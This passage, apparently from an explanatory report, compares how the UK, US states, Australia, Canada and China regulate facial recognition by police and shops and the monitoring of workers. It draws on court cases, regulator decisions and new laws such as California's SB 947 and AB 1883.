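The main limit on live cameras is that their use must be "intelligence led and proportionate". The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says this means using them only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". With a watchlist as long as London's, officers could believe that about almost any busy street. The Metropolitan Police's own policy is stricter for deployments based on specific intelligence, requiring that the person be *likely* to be at a particular place.

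The law will also need to define "wanted". At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or registration rules. Most of the 86 were apparently complying with the law. Police may have good reason to check on them, but Parliament should decide openly whether they can.

TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that Jones said she would not expect police to use the technology to find someone with an unpaid parking fine. But the Home Office's announcement sets no minimum level of seriousness for offences and has no list of them like the EU's. techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework* says the government had also asked who should authorise the use of facial recognition and when police should be able to search other databases. The announcement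 leaves both questions open and has no new rules on watchlists.

A senior police officer normally authorises a deployment of live facial recognition. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) argues for independent authorisation and for a limited set of purposes written into law. A judge or commissioner who approved each watchlist would have more reason than a superintendent from the same force to ask why a particular group of people was on it.

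The proposal on bias is firmer. It would require any technology that law enforcement uses to undergo rigorous, independent testing for discrimination by age, sex or race. The Bridges ruling already requires police forces to take reasonable steps to check for such bias, but lets them do it themselves. Since the same software can pass at one match threshold and fail at another, the tests will have to cover the settings that police use.

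An independent watchdog would advise on standards and monitor compliance. Under the original proposal, described in Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, it would take over the work of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator. In extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a police force from using the technology.

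*Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) argues that data protection law must remain central. Police would then answer to at least two regulators, which could disagree about the same deployment unless the law specifies which one decides.

### The Bill and the missing details

The government plans to put the framework into its Police Reform Bill and leave detailed standards to a code of practice, which police would have to follow. It has promised to consult the new watchdog while developing the code. Unless ministers set up an interim body, that work can't start until the Bill has passed, so the cameras may be in use long before there are detailed rules for them.

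William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (17 November 2026) but said they lacked detail in several key areas. He asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether a particular use was effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He also asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code. That matters because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act.

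Webster supports the legislation and considers it urgent. He has seen forces run their deployments differently, and a national code could reduce those differences. When he made his statement, the government had not introduced the Bill in Parliament, and both Houses must pass it before it becomes law.

Meanwhile, the police can keep expanding their use of the technology. Carlo had called for a halt during the consultation, but the government put £11 million into more vans. Big Brother Watch (2026) complained that facial recognition had already spread through police forces and private companies without specific legislation. Delay benefits the police because every new deployment makes a strict law more disruptive. But a halt would also have a downside, because some of the people the police catch with the cameras are dangerous.

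### Different rules for shops

A shop and a police force can run similar software on the same street under quite different rules.

| | Police | Shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main test for using biometric data | Strictly necessary for law enforcement | Usually, necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts, and in the substantial public interest |
| Human Rights Act | Applies directly | Doesn't apply directly |
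| Bias | Must take reasonable steps to check for it | Mustn't discriminate against customers, but has no equivalent general duty to check |
| Who goes on the watchlist | Published policy and national guidance | The company's own criteria, within data protection law |
| What the government plans | An Act, a code and a watchdog | A separate code |

A customer therefore can't simply use the Bridges ruling against a supermarket, but she can complain to the ICO, which can fine a company or order it to stop. The ICO investigated Facewatch, which runs shared watchlists, and concluded in 2023 that the company had a legitimate purpose. Facewatch had already agreed to changes, including a focus on repeat offenders and serious offences.

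The government's consultation was mainly about law enforcement. Page argued in *Two cameras, two rules* that police and private users of live facial recognition in public places should have to meet consistent standards. In July 2026, a parliamentary committee member asked the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, about private companies, and she referred to existing case law and data protection duties, according to Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. By November, the government had accepted that businesses needed their own code.

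The code will cover businesses that use facial recognition to tackle crime, and the government wants it to complement police work. A useful code would specify how much evidence a shop needs before it lists someone, how it must tell that person, and who hears appeals. Webster asked how anyone would enforce it. Shops will have a strong reason to comply if the ICO can treat a breach of the code as a breach of data protection law. A code that is only advisory would do little to help the customer whom Home Bargains wrongly listed over toilet roll.

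### Monitoring at work

The government's plan doesn't cover ordinary monitoring of employees. Employers must follow data protection law, which the ICO explained in guidance in October 2023. Under the guidance, monitoring can be lawful, but employers should choose the least intrusive method that achieves their purpose. They should also consult workers or their representatives first, unless they have a good reason not to.

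An employer must write an impact assessment before starting high-risk monitoring, such as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) examples of keystroke logging and the use of workers' biometric data. The ICO accepts secret monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime, and says that senior managers should authorise it. People can expect more privacy when working at home than in an office.

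The ICO applied these principles in February 2024 when it ordered Serco Leisure and several associated trusts to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record attendance. The scans covered more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. Serco had argued that staff could abuse sign-in sheets and ID cards. The ICO replied that Serco hadn't shown this to be a widespread problem, and that the company could discipline anyone who cheated.

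Serco hadn't offered its staff a clear alternative, and had presented the scans as a requirement for getting paid. The ICO gave it three months to destroy the biometric data it wasn't legally required to keep, but did not fine it. The ICO can stop an organisation by issuing a notice, subject to appeal, whereas the planned police watchdog would have to seek a court injunction.

Two recent Acts affect workers, one by weakening their protection and the other by strengthening it. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has given employers more freedom to let software alone make serious decisions, provided those decisions don't use especially sensitive data, such as health records. The employer must tell the worker about the decision and let her contest it and obtain human intervention. The insurance claims handler with the low activity score could therefore demand that a person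 look at her case, but usually only after the software had decided it.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 contains no general rules on monitoring. Before the 2024 election, Labour had promised that employers would have to consult and negotiate with unions or staff representatives before introducing surveillance technology, but the Act doesn't include that duty. It does shorten the time that most employees must work before they can claim unfair dismissal, from two years to six months, starting in January 2027. More employees dismissed because of a score could then ask a tribunal to decide whether their employer acted reasonably.

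Britain also has no equivalent of the EU's ban on inferring workers' emotions. A British call centre that wanted to use software to flag irritated voices would have to justify this under data protection law. That should be difficult, because such software measures feelings poorly, but no one may ask for a justification until a worker complains.

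## What do federal and state laws in the United States cover?

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and no federal law specifically about facial recognition or monitoring workers. Congress has instead regulated particular kinds of data, such as medical records and credit reports. Broader privacy bills failed in 2022 and 2024, partly because legislators disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether people should be able to sue companies. People's protection therefore depends on who is watching them and which state they are in. The Constitution restrains the police but not shops or private employers, so most of the rules for private surveillance come from the states.

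### When does watching become a search?

The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have mostly asked whether the police intruded on privacy that the person could reasonably expect.

Tracking a person's movements in public did not previously count as a search under the Fourth Amendment. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a radio beeper in a container of chemicals and used it to follow a car to a drug laboratory. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not a search because anyone on the road could have seen where the car went.

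That reasoning applies better to an afternoon of tracking than to four months of it. Police investigating a series of robberies got 127 days of location records from Timothy Carpenter's phone company, averaging 101 locations per day. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was a search. No officer could have followed him everywhere for that long, or retraced all his earlier movements once he became a suspect. The court said it wasn't questioning ordinary security cameras, but it didn't say whether that still holds when software links many of them.

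In 2021, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland and Virginia applied *Carpenter* to aerial cameras. Baltimore's police had used planes to photograph about 90 per cent of the city for up to 12 hours a day. People appeared only as dots, but the court thought police could work out who they were from where the dots started and ended each day, and it ruled that the surveillance was a search.

The latest Supreme Court ruling, *Chatrie v. United States*, came on 29 June 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police used a "geofence warrant" to make Google identify phones that had been near the scene. The court held by six votes to three that getting Okello Chatrie's records was a search, "even though for only a limited time", as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes the majority. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a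 Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) contrasts the few hours of data in this case with the days or months in *Carpenter*. The justices left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was specific enough, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

Number-plate readers fall somewhere between the beeper in *Knotts* and the phone in *Carpenter*. Two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, sued over the city's network of 176 Flock cameras, which police can search without a warrant. WHRO (2026) reports that the cameras photographed one resident's car 475 times in four and a half months and the other's 325 times. Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city on 27 January in *Schmidt v Norfolk* (2026) because he thought the network wasn't extensive enough to be unconstitutional, according to The Record's *Judge dismisses case alleging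 use of Flock cameras in Virginia city*. Bloomberg Law's *Court Finds Norfolk's License Plate Cameras Are Constitutional* (2026) reports that he accepted plate readers might become unconstitutional "someday".

Even the first resident was photographed only three or four times a day, compared with 101 recorded locations a day in Carpenter, so the ruling is understandable. But if the test is how much the cameras reveal, it is hard for a city to tell when it has bought too many. The totals also cover only Norfolk's own cameras, though Flock's customers can let each other search their camera data.

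The residents appealed, and *Chatrie* should help them because it weakens the argument that limited tracking isn't a search. The city can answer that a phone goes into its owner's bedroom, while a plate reader records only cars on public roads. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on live facial recognition. Under these cases, a single face scan on a main shopping street looks more like *Knotts*, while a searchable record of someone's movements looks more like *Carpenter*.

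### Local limits on police

Some cities and states have restricted facial recognition without waiting for the courts. In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using it, and Boston followed in 2020. Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public. Maine mostly limits police facial recognition searches to serious crimes, and Montana generally requires a warrant for them. Other places have loosened their rules, including Virginia, which imposed a near-ban on local police use in 2021 and relaxed it a year later.

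A local ban is easy to get around. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A city also can't bind federal agents, so San Francisco's ban doesn't stop immigration officers from scanning faces there with their phones.

Detroit took a different approach in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Its officers may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, or show a witness a matched photograph without separate evidence against that person. The second rule addresses the mistake that led to Porcha Woodruff's arrest. It may protect innocent people better than a ban that police can evade, but it doesn't address objections to the search itself.

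### Biometric data in Illinois and Texas

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 has cost companies more than most privacy laws because the people it protects can sue. Before a company collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry, it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. The company may not sell the data and must publish a schedule for destroying it. The law exempts government agencies, including the Chicago police.

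The consent rule is weaker at work than it sounds because an employer can make signing the release a condition of the job. It still requires employers to disclose what they are doing, and many were sued for installing fingerprint time clocks without asking anyone to sign.

In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue the theme park company Six Flags for taking her teenage son's thumbprint, without showing any further harm. In 2023 it ruled against the restaurant chain White Castle, holding that every scan was a separate violation. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. An employee who scanned her finger twice a day for 250 days could have claimed $500,000 for negligence alone. White Castle estimated that it might owe $17 billion.

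Illinois amended the law in August 2024 so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method. That employee's claim would now be worth $1,000. The change was reasonable, because the earlier damages could have bankrupted a hamburger chain over its time clocks and bore little relation to the harm. A company with 10,000 employees could still owe $10 million.

Texas has a similar law with a different enforcer:

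| | Illinois | Texas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | Written, after written notice | Required after notice, but needn't be written |
| Who can sue | The people affected | Only the state's attorney general |
| Amount | $1,000 or $5,000 per person | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Largest settlement | $650 million from Facebook (2021) | $1.4 billion from Meta (2024) |
| Who gets the money | People who filed claims, and their lawyers | Mainly the state |

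Both settlements concerned Facebook's software for recognising people in photographs. The Texas settlement was larger, but Texans must rely on their attorney general to bring a case, and he is unlikely to sue a small employer over its time clock.

Clearview AI also faced lawsuits under Illinois's law. In 2022 the company settled a case with the ACLU by agreeing not to sell its face database to most private businesses anywhere in the country. It could not afford a large payment in a separate class action, so in 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave people whose pictures it had copied into the database a 23 per cent stake in the company.

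### The order against Rite Aid

In states without a biometric law, the main protection against face recognition in shops comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It used this power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used low-quality pictures, hadn't tested the system's accuracy, and had told staff not to reveal the technology to customers. Besides the five-year ban, the order required the company to delete the pictures and any algorithms it had built from them. If Rite Aid resumed face recognition after the ban, it would have to investigate customers' complaints and tell customers when it put them on a watchlist.

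The FTC's order binds only Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in October 2025. Other retailers can treat it as a warning, but the FTC hasn't turned it into a general rule, and the agency's priorities change with its leadership.

### What federal law and New York require of employers

Federal wiretap law generally bans the interception of calls and messages, but its exceptions allow most of the monitoring employers want to do. An employer can listen to calls on its own telephone system in the ordinary course of business, read messages stored on its own servers, and monitor almost anything if the worker has consented, for example by signing a policy on her first day.

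One limit comes from *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), in which a supervisor had overheard a saleswoman discussing a job interview with a friend. A federal appeals court held that the employer could listen to a personal call only long enough to find out that it was personal. A supervisor listening live can stop at that point, but software that transcribes every call has recorded the whole conversation before anyone decides whether it was personal.

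Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their pay or conditions, whether or not they have a union. Employers may not spy on this activity or give workers the impression that they are. In 2022 the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, proposed treating intrusive monitoring as presumptively illegal if it would discourage such activity. Her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

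Existing software makes this a practical concern. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature, describes a product that uses staff surveys and personnel data to calculate a "Union Vulnerability Index" for groups and locations. A worker would struggle to prove that her employer had spied on her organising if it had only studied estimates of where discontent was likely.

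Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor email, phone calls or internet use to give new employees written notice. Employees must acknowledge the notice, and employers must also post it where staff can see it. The attorney general can seek $500 for a first offence, rising to $3,000 for a third. The law doesn't limit what employers may collect.

### California's four workplace laws

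In October 2025, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad bill on automated decisions at work. According to BenefitsPRO (2025), he agreed that workers needed protection but thought the bill could require burdensome notices even for fairly harmless software, and he objected to its limits on customer ratings. The bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, later introduced a narrower one, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 along with three related bills.

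| | SB 947 | SB 951 | AB 1883 | AB 1331 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it does | Bans discipline or dismissal by software alone | Adds details about AI to notices of mass layoffs | Bans AI tools that infer employees' emotions or collect neural data | Bans surveillance of employees in workplace bathrooms |
| Main exceptions | Some union agreements; some federal aerospace and defence work | Seasonal and some project jobs; disasters and war | Safety, to a disputed extent; the same federal work | Court orders; simple badges and alarms; the same federal work |
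| Penalty | $500 per violation | Up to $500 per day | Up to $500 per violation | Up to $500 per violation |
| Starts | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| What legislators dropped | Protection for contractors; a ban on using predictions of behaviour | 90 days' notice; priority for other jobs at the company | Limits on facial and gait recognition | Break rooms and other staff areas; off-duty hours |

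The final text of California's *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026) applies to public and private employers of any size. A person must corroborate software's result before an employer relies primarily on it to discipline or dismiss a worker. Employers also may not use software to infer protected characteristics such as religion, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punish them for it. No other state has banned dismissal by software alone, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

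SB 951 is more about layoffs than surveillance. Employers that have had 75 or more people at a site must already give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more of them within a month. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the notice must now include how many jobs it is replacing, which tasks it will take over and what type of system it is, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). The state will publish summaries. This would give the public better information about layoffs like Meta's, but employers decide whether AI was a substantial cause, and few will want to admit it. New York added a similar question to its layoff form in 2025, and Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that no company had yet ticked the box.

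California's AB 1883 is broader in one respect than the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) does not limit the ban on predicting emotions to biometric data, although ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it that way. The law also covers tools that collect employees' communications, so an employer could not use AI to label an employee "resentful" based on an email, a practice that is probably legal in the EU. However, AB 1883 protects only employees, while the European Commission extends the EU's ban to job applicants.

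The safety exception is badly drafted. The law doesn't prohibit a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that any safety use is legal, including a headband that reads a miner's brainwaves to detect fatigue. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* interprets it more narrowly, as allowing safety tools only if they do neither of the things the law bans. A court might prefer the broader reading, because the narrower one makes the exception redundant.

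California's AB 1331 covers all surveillance tools, with or without AI. An older state law already banned sound and video recording in workplace bathrooms, so AB 1331 mainly affects devices such as scanners and location trackers, which employees may usually leave outside. But the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026) lets employers check when someone enters and leaves the bathroom, so they could still work out how long a worker spent there, which many warehouse workers object to.

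California's labour commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce SB 947, AB 1883 and AB 1331. Earlier versions of all three would have let workers sue. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* notes that legislators removed this right from AB 1883, although the final text still mentions employees recovering penalties. A separate California law often lets employees sue for labour penalties on the state's behalf, so courts may have to decide whether workers can use it here.

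### A dismissal under SB 947

Suppose the insurance claims handler who scored 64 on a day of difficult work lives in California, and her manager wants to dismiss her in August 2027 because of several similar scores. SB 947 covers data analytics that produce a score to guide decisions, so it probably covers her software. But her employer might argue that such a simple formula is a "calculator", which the law excludes.

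Someone must corroborate the score before the manager can rely primarily on it. A reviewer who looked at her finished work would find the disputed claim she had decided, and the colleague she coached could account for another missing hour. The reviewer should then conclude that the score was misleading, and the employer could not use it.

But the law also lets the reviewer corroborate the score with the same data that produced it. A less careful reviewer could open the activity log, confirm that the worker had used her keyboard or mouse in only 258 of 480 minutes, and approve the dismissal. The June version of the bill required an independent investigation, which would have made such an approval much harder to defend.

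If an employer relies primarily on software to dismiss a worker, it must tell her so in writing, state that a person corroborated the result, and name someone she can contact. She can ask for a description of the data about her but not a copy, which the earlier version would have allowed. If the case reaches the labour commissioner or a court, the employer has to prove that it either followed these rules or didn't rely primarily on the software. This helps the worker because she can't know how her manager reached the decision.

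The employer can still easily avoid the review. Most American employees work "at will", so a company can dismiss them without giving a reason. A manager could say that the score was only one of several factors. A $500 penalty won't deter a large insurer either, although a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees.

### Were the employers right to object?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 over compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says employers must meet SB 947's duties in addition to existing regulations. In the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), farmers complained that SB 947 regulates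 low-risk software and that AB 1883 severely restricts productivity monitoring.

The complaint about AB 1883 applies more to the early drafts than to the law Newsom signed, which does not restrict ordinary productivity monitoring. The cost of SB 947 also looks modest for an employer that already has a manager check the facts before a dismissal. The objection about overlapping rules is stronger, especially for small firms without a legal department.

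The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored or co-sponsored all four laws, called them the strongest AI guardrails in the country. That may be true, but protections elsewhere in the country are weak. Employers in California can still log keystrokes, take screenshots and rank staff by activity score.

### Privacy rules, Colorado and the threat of a federal override

California's privacy agency has its own rules on automated decisions, which larger businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. They apply when software makes an important decision, such as whom to hire or dismiss, without meaningful human involvement. The business must explain the system before using it and, on request, tell people how the system reached a decision about them. People can often opt out, unless the business lets them appeal to a human who can change the result. SB 947 leaves these rules in place,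 so some employers will have to give one notice before they use the software and another after they dismiss someone.

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in important decisions, including those about jobs. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems. After businesses opposed it, the state postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people when software influences a decision, explaining bad outcomes, and letting them correct their data and ask for human review.

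The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that passed them. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's original law weeks before the state replaced it.

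Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, so an executive order can't. Companies fairly complain that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow, but Congress hasn't offered one good set to replace them. ABC News reported that when Newsom signed the California laws, he criticised Trump for the lack of comprehensive federal rules. The day before, Trump had announced a voluntary agreement with technology companies.

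If Congress overrides state AI laws, the effect on surveillance will depend on how it defines an AI law. AB 1883 applies only to tools that use AI, so it would probably be overridden. Illinois's biometric law and California's bathroom law apply whether or not a company uses AI, so they might remain in force.

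## How do Australia, Canada, China and Hong Kong regulate it?

Australia lets a shop scan its customers' faces if the shop has good grounds to believe it needs to. Ontario, Canada's largest province, makes employers disclose monitoring but doesn't limit it. China restricts how businesses use facial recognition but leaves the police largely free to use it. In Hong Kong, police officers approve their own force's searches.

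### The Australian shops

From November 2018 to November 2021, the hardware chain Bunnings ran live facial recognition in more than 60 Australian stores. The system compared everyone who came in with a watchlist of people Bunnings linked to violence, serious theft or refund fraud. If there was no match, it deleted the facial data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds. *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, estimates that the cameras captured hundreds of thousands of people. The privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled in 2024 that Bunnings' use of the system was unlawful.

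Australia's Privacy Act generally requires consent to collect biometric data. Exceptions include cases where an organisation reasonably believes it must collect the data to deal with unlawful activity or prevent a serious threat to someone's safety. Bunnings relied on both exceptions, and on 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can replace a regulator's decision with its own, accepted both arguments.

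Bunnings also argued that it never "collected" the faces it deleted within milliseconds. The tribunal disagreed because the law sets no minimum time that data must be held to count as collected. If the tribunal had accepted the argument, the consent rule would not have applied to most live facial recognition in shops, except for people on a watchlist.

Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology* explains that Kind had asked whether the scanning was necessary, while the tribunal asked whether Bunnings reasonably believed it was. Both considered whether the system suited the problem, whether less intrusive alternatives existed, and whether the benefits justified the loss of privacy. But a retailer can meet the tribunal's test with a reasonable belief that turns out to be wrong. *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings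 & Privacy Commissioner*, by another law firm, KWM, says the tribunal only had to decide whether Bunnings' view was reasonably open to it, without choosing between competing views.

The tribunal thought it was. Bunnings had a serious problem with repeat offenders, and its stores are huge, have several entrances and sell axes, which can be used as weapons. No other security measure could recognise a known offender at the door. The evidence that the system worked was more mixed. KWM mentions the large number of matches and alerts, which show that listed people came in but not that the system made anyone safer. The tribunal also accepted evidence that theft had fallen significantly, according to Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial*.

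The tribunal still found that Bunnings had not been open enough about the system. Its signs had mentioned only video surveillance, or surveillance that "may include facial recognition", and it had done no formal privacy assessment. Bunnings argued that describing the system in its privacy policy would have tipped off offenders. The tribunal said a warning might deter them.

Vladimirova, in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, argues that the ruling makes consent optional for any organisation with a "risk-management narrative based on personal statements". That is too pessimistic, because the tribunal tested Bunnings' belief against objective evidence. But she is right that the organisation collecting the data makes the first decision, and that nobody may check it for years. Kind, the privacy commissioner, did not appeal, but in OAIC's *Privacy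 Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* she told retailers to treat the decision as a useful case study "rather than a green light".

Kmart, a discount chain with the same owner as Bunnings, had a weaker case. Between June 2020 and July 2022 it used facial recognition in 28 stores to catch people who took an item off the shelf and "returned" it for a refund. According to Kind (2025), in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)*, the system took five or six images of everyone at the entrance and again of anyone at the returns counter. It compared the face at the counter with those of people who had recently entered. Kmart therefore had to keep images of innocent customers' faces, whereas Bunnings could delete them almost at once.

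Kind listed less intrusive options. Kmart could have put the returns counter at or before the entrance, used electronic tags to stop people leaving with unpaid goods, or required proof of purchase, which it began to do in 2024. Staff said the new rule had made some customers more aggressive. Kind accepted that this mattered but pointed out that refusing a refund can cause a confrontation whatever method staff use. She also found that the fraud prevented was small compared with both the estimated total and Kmart's annual revenue of A$9.2 billion.

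Kind ordered Kmart to apologise, publish an explanation and not repeat the practice, but did not fine it. The tribunal is reviewing her decision, with hearings due in early 2027, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. The Bunnings ruling may not help Kmart, because Kind had already considered whether the company's belief was reasonable and found no evidence that it had assessed the alternatives other than by relying on its managers' experience.

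On 1 December 2026, Bunnings announced that it would bring back facial recognition in South Australia in February 2027 and in Victoria from the middle of that year. It recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive or violent incidents in its Australian stores in 2025–26, according to Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia* (2026). The company now promises to delete non-matching faces within two seconds, which is a maximum rather than an average, but is about 480 times the figure the tribunal considered. Two seconds is still too short to build a record of customers' visits, so I doubt the change would alter the result. A retailer that kept everyone's face for a month couldn't rely on the same reasoning.

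### Australian workplaces

An Australian worker's protection depends on which state she works in. In New South Wales, an employer must normally give 14 days' written notice before it starts monitoring staff with cameras, computer software or location trackers, and needs a magistrate's permission to do so secretly. Victoria bans cameras and microphones in workplace toilets and changing rooms but has no similar notice rule for computer monitoring. Queensland has no law specifically on workplace surveillance. If the insurance claims handler with the low activity score worked in Sydney, her employer would have to warn her about the software, but in Brisbane it might not have to. These laws would not stop the employer from using the score in either city.

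Australia's federal Privacy Act largely exempts private employers' handling of employee records. In 2019 the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, ruled that this exemption covers records an employer already holds, but not data it has yet to collect. It therefore found that a Queensland sawmill had unfairly dismissed Jeremy Lee, a worker who refused to sign in with a fingerprint scanner.

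A report from the University of Technology Sydney in October 2026 called the workplace laws "complicated, confusing and riddled with gaps". Information Age's *AI 'supercharging' surveillance of Australian workers* (2026) says the report recommends requiring monitoring to be "fair and reasonable" and letting workers take complaints to the Fair Work Commission. One union told the report's researchers that some warehouse staff had panic attacks before going into work. The union wants reform, and its account doesn't show how common the problem is. But a route for complaints would be useful even if such cases are rare.

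Some states are acting on their own. In July 2026, Victoria's government proposed letting employers collect biometric data only when nothing less intrusive is available, and banning the use of biometrics to read workers' emotions. New South Wales introduced legislation in late 2025 on software that allocates work, with powers for unions to investigate it. The federal government has moved more slowly. It promised facial recognition protections and a general "fair and reasonable" test for personal data in 2023, but has yet to implement them, according to LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful?*

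### Ontario's written policies

Since October 2022, Ontario employers with 25 or more employees have had to write a policy on electronic monitoring. The policy must state whether the employer monitors staff electronically and, if so, how, in what circumstances and for what purposes. Employers must give employees a copy.

The law explicitly leaves employers free to use the information they collect. An insurer in Toronto could write in its policy, "We log keyboard and mouse activity on all company computers throughout the working day to assess productivity and for discipline", and then judge a claims handler by her activity score. She could complain to the labour ministry if she never received the policy, but not about excessive monitoring or a misleading score.

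Disclosure has some value, because many workers don't know that their employer monitors them, and a union can't bargain over software it doesn't know about. But a worker with no union and no other job offer can do little with the information.

Other Canadian laws leave much of this gap open. The federal privacy law covers employees in federally regulated industries, such as banks and airlines, but not most other private-sector employees. British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec have their own laws for private employers, but Ontario doesn't. Since 2012, Ontario's courts have let people sue over serious intrusions into their privacy, but few workers can afford to sue an employer over keystroke logs.

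In a review commissioned by the province's privacy commissioner, Molnar recommends protections beyond notification: limits on what employers collect and what they use it for, transparency about algorithms, stronger data rights and enforcement, and protection for whistleblowers and union activity. Notice is not enough because nearly all the monitoring tools he catalogues can pick up personal or health information that has nothing to do with work, even if an employer's policy accurately describes them as productivity tools.

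Quebec has gone further by requiring organisations to report a biometric database to the privacy regulator at least 60 days before using it, and to offer people another way to prove their identity.

### Body cameras in Edmonton

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Alberta, began testing facial recognition on body cameras from Axon, an American company. Axon had decided in 2019 not to sell this technology after its ethics board advised against it. About 50 officers were to take part, with a watchlist of roughly 7,000 people. Police had listed 724 people because of serious warrants and 6,341 because they were flagged as a risk, for example for past violence.

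Officers on the street received no alerts, and specialists were to check the matches later. This is a sensible way to measure errors, since nobody gets stopped because of a wrong match. However, the test still scanned members of the public without asking them, and body cameras can go places a van can't, including people's homes.

The force sent its privacy impact assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner on 2 December, the same day it announced the trial, and started the trial before she had finished reviewing the assessment. As with Ontario's monitoring policies, the force had to produce a document but didn't need permission to begin. A review can still influence a permanent system, but by then the force has bought equipment, trained staff and announced its plans.

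### China's rules for businesses

China's internet regulator and police ministry jointly issued rules on facial recognition that took effect on 1 June 2025. A business needs a specific purpose and "sufficient necessity" to use it. If another method would achieve the same purpose, face scanning can't be the only way to verify someone's identity, so a housing estate where key cards work must let residents use them. On paper, the rules are stricter than Australia's law about offering alternatives.

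The rules also require clear notice and an impact assessment. If a business relies on consent, people must be able to give it freely and withdraw it. Face data should normally stay on the device that collected it, and businesses may keep it only as long as necessary. Operators may install facial recognition in public places only where public security requires it, and they must put up prominent signs. They may not install it in hotel rooms, toilets or changing rooms. Once an organisation stores the face data of 100,000 people, it must register with the provincial internet regulator within 30 working days.

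People can enforce some of these protections in court. Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had replaced fingerprint entry for annual pass holders with face scans. In 2020, before the new rules existed, a court relied on more general law to award him 1,038 yuan (about US$160) and order the park to delete his face data. Regulators can also impose fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover under China's main privacy law.

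The state keeps much wider powers. The same privacy law lets public bodies process personal data without consent to carry out their legal duties, and withhold notice if giving it would interfere with those duties. The facial recognition rules allow cameras in public places for public security. They also exempt research and algorithm training, which helps the companies that supply the police. Separate regulations on public-security video, in force since April 2025, require operators to keep recordings for at least 30 days and to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need the recordings.

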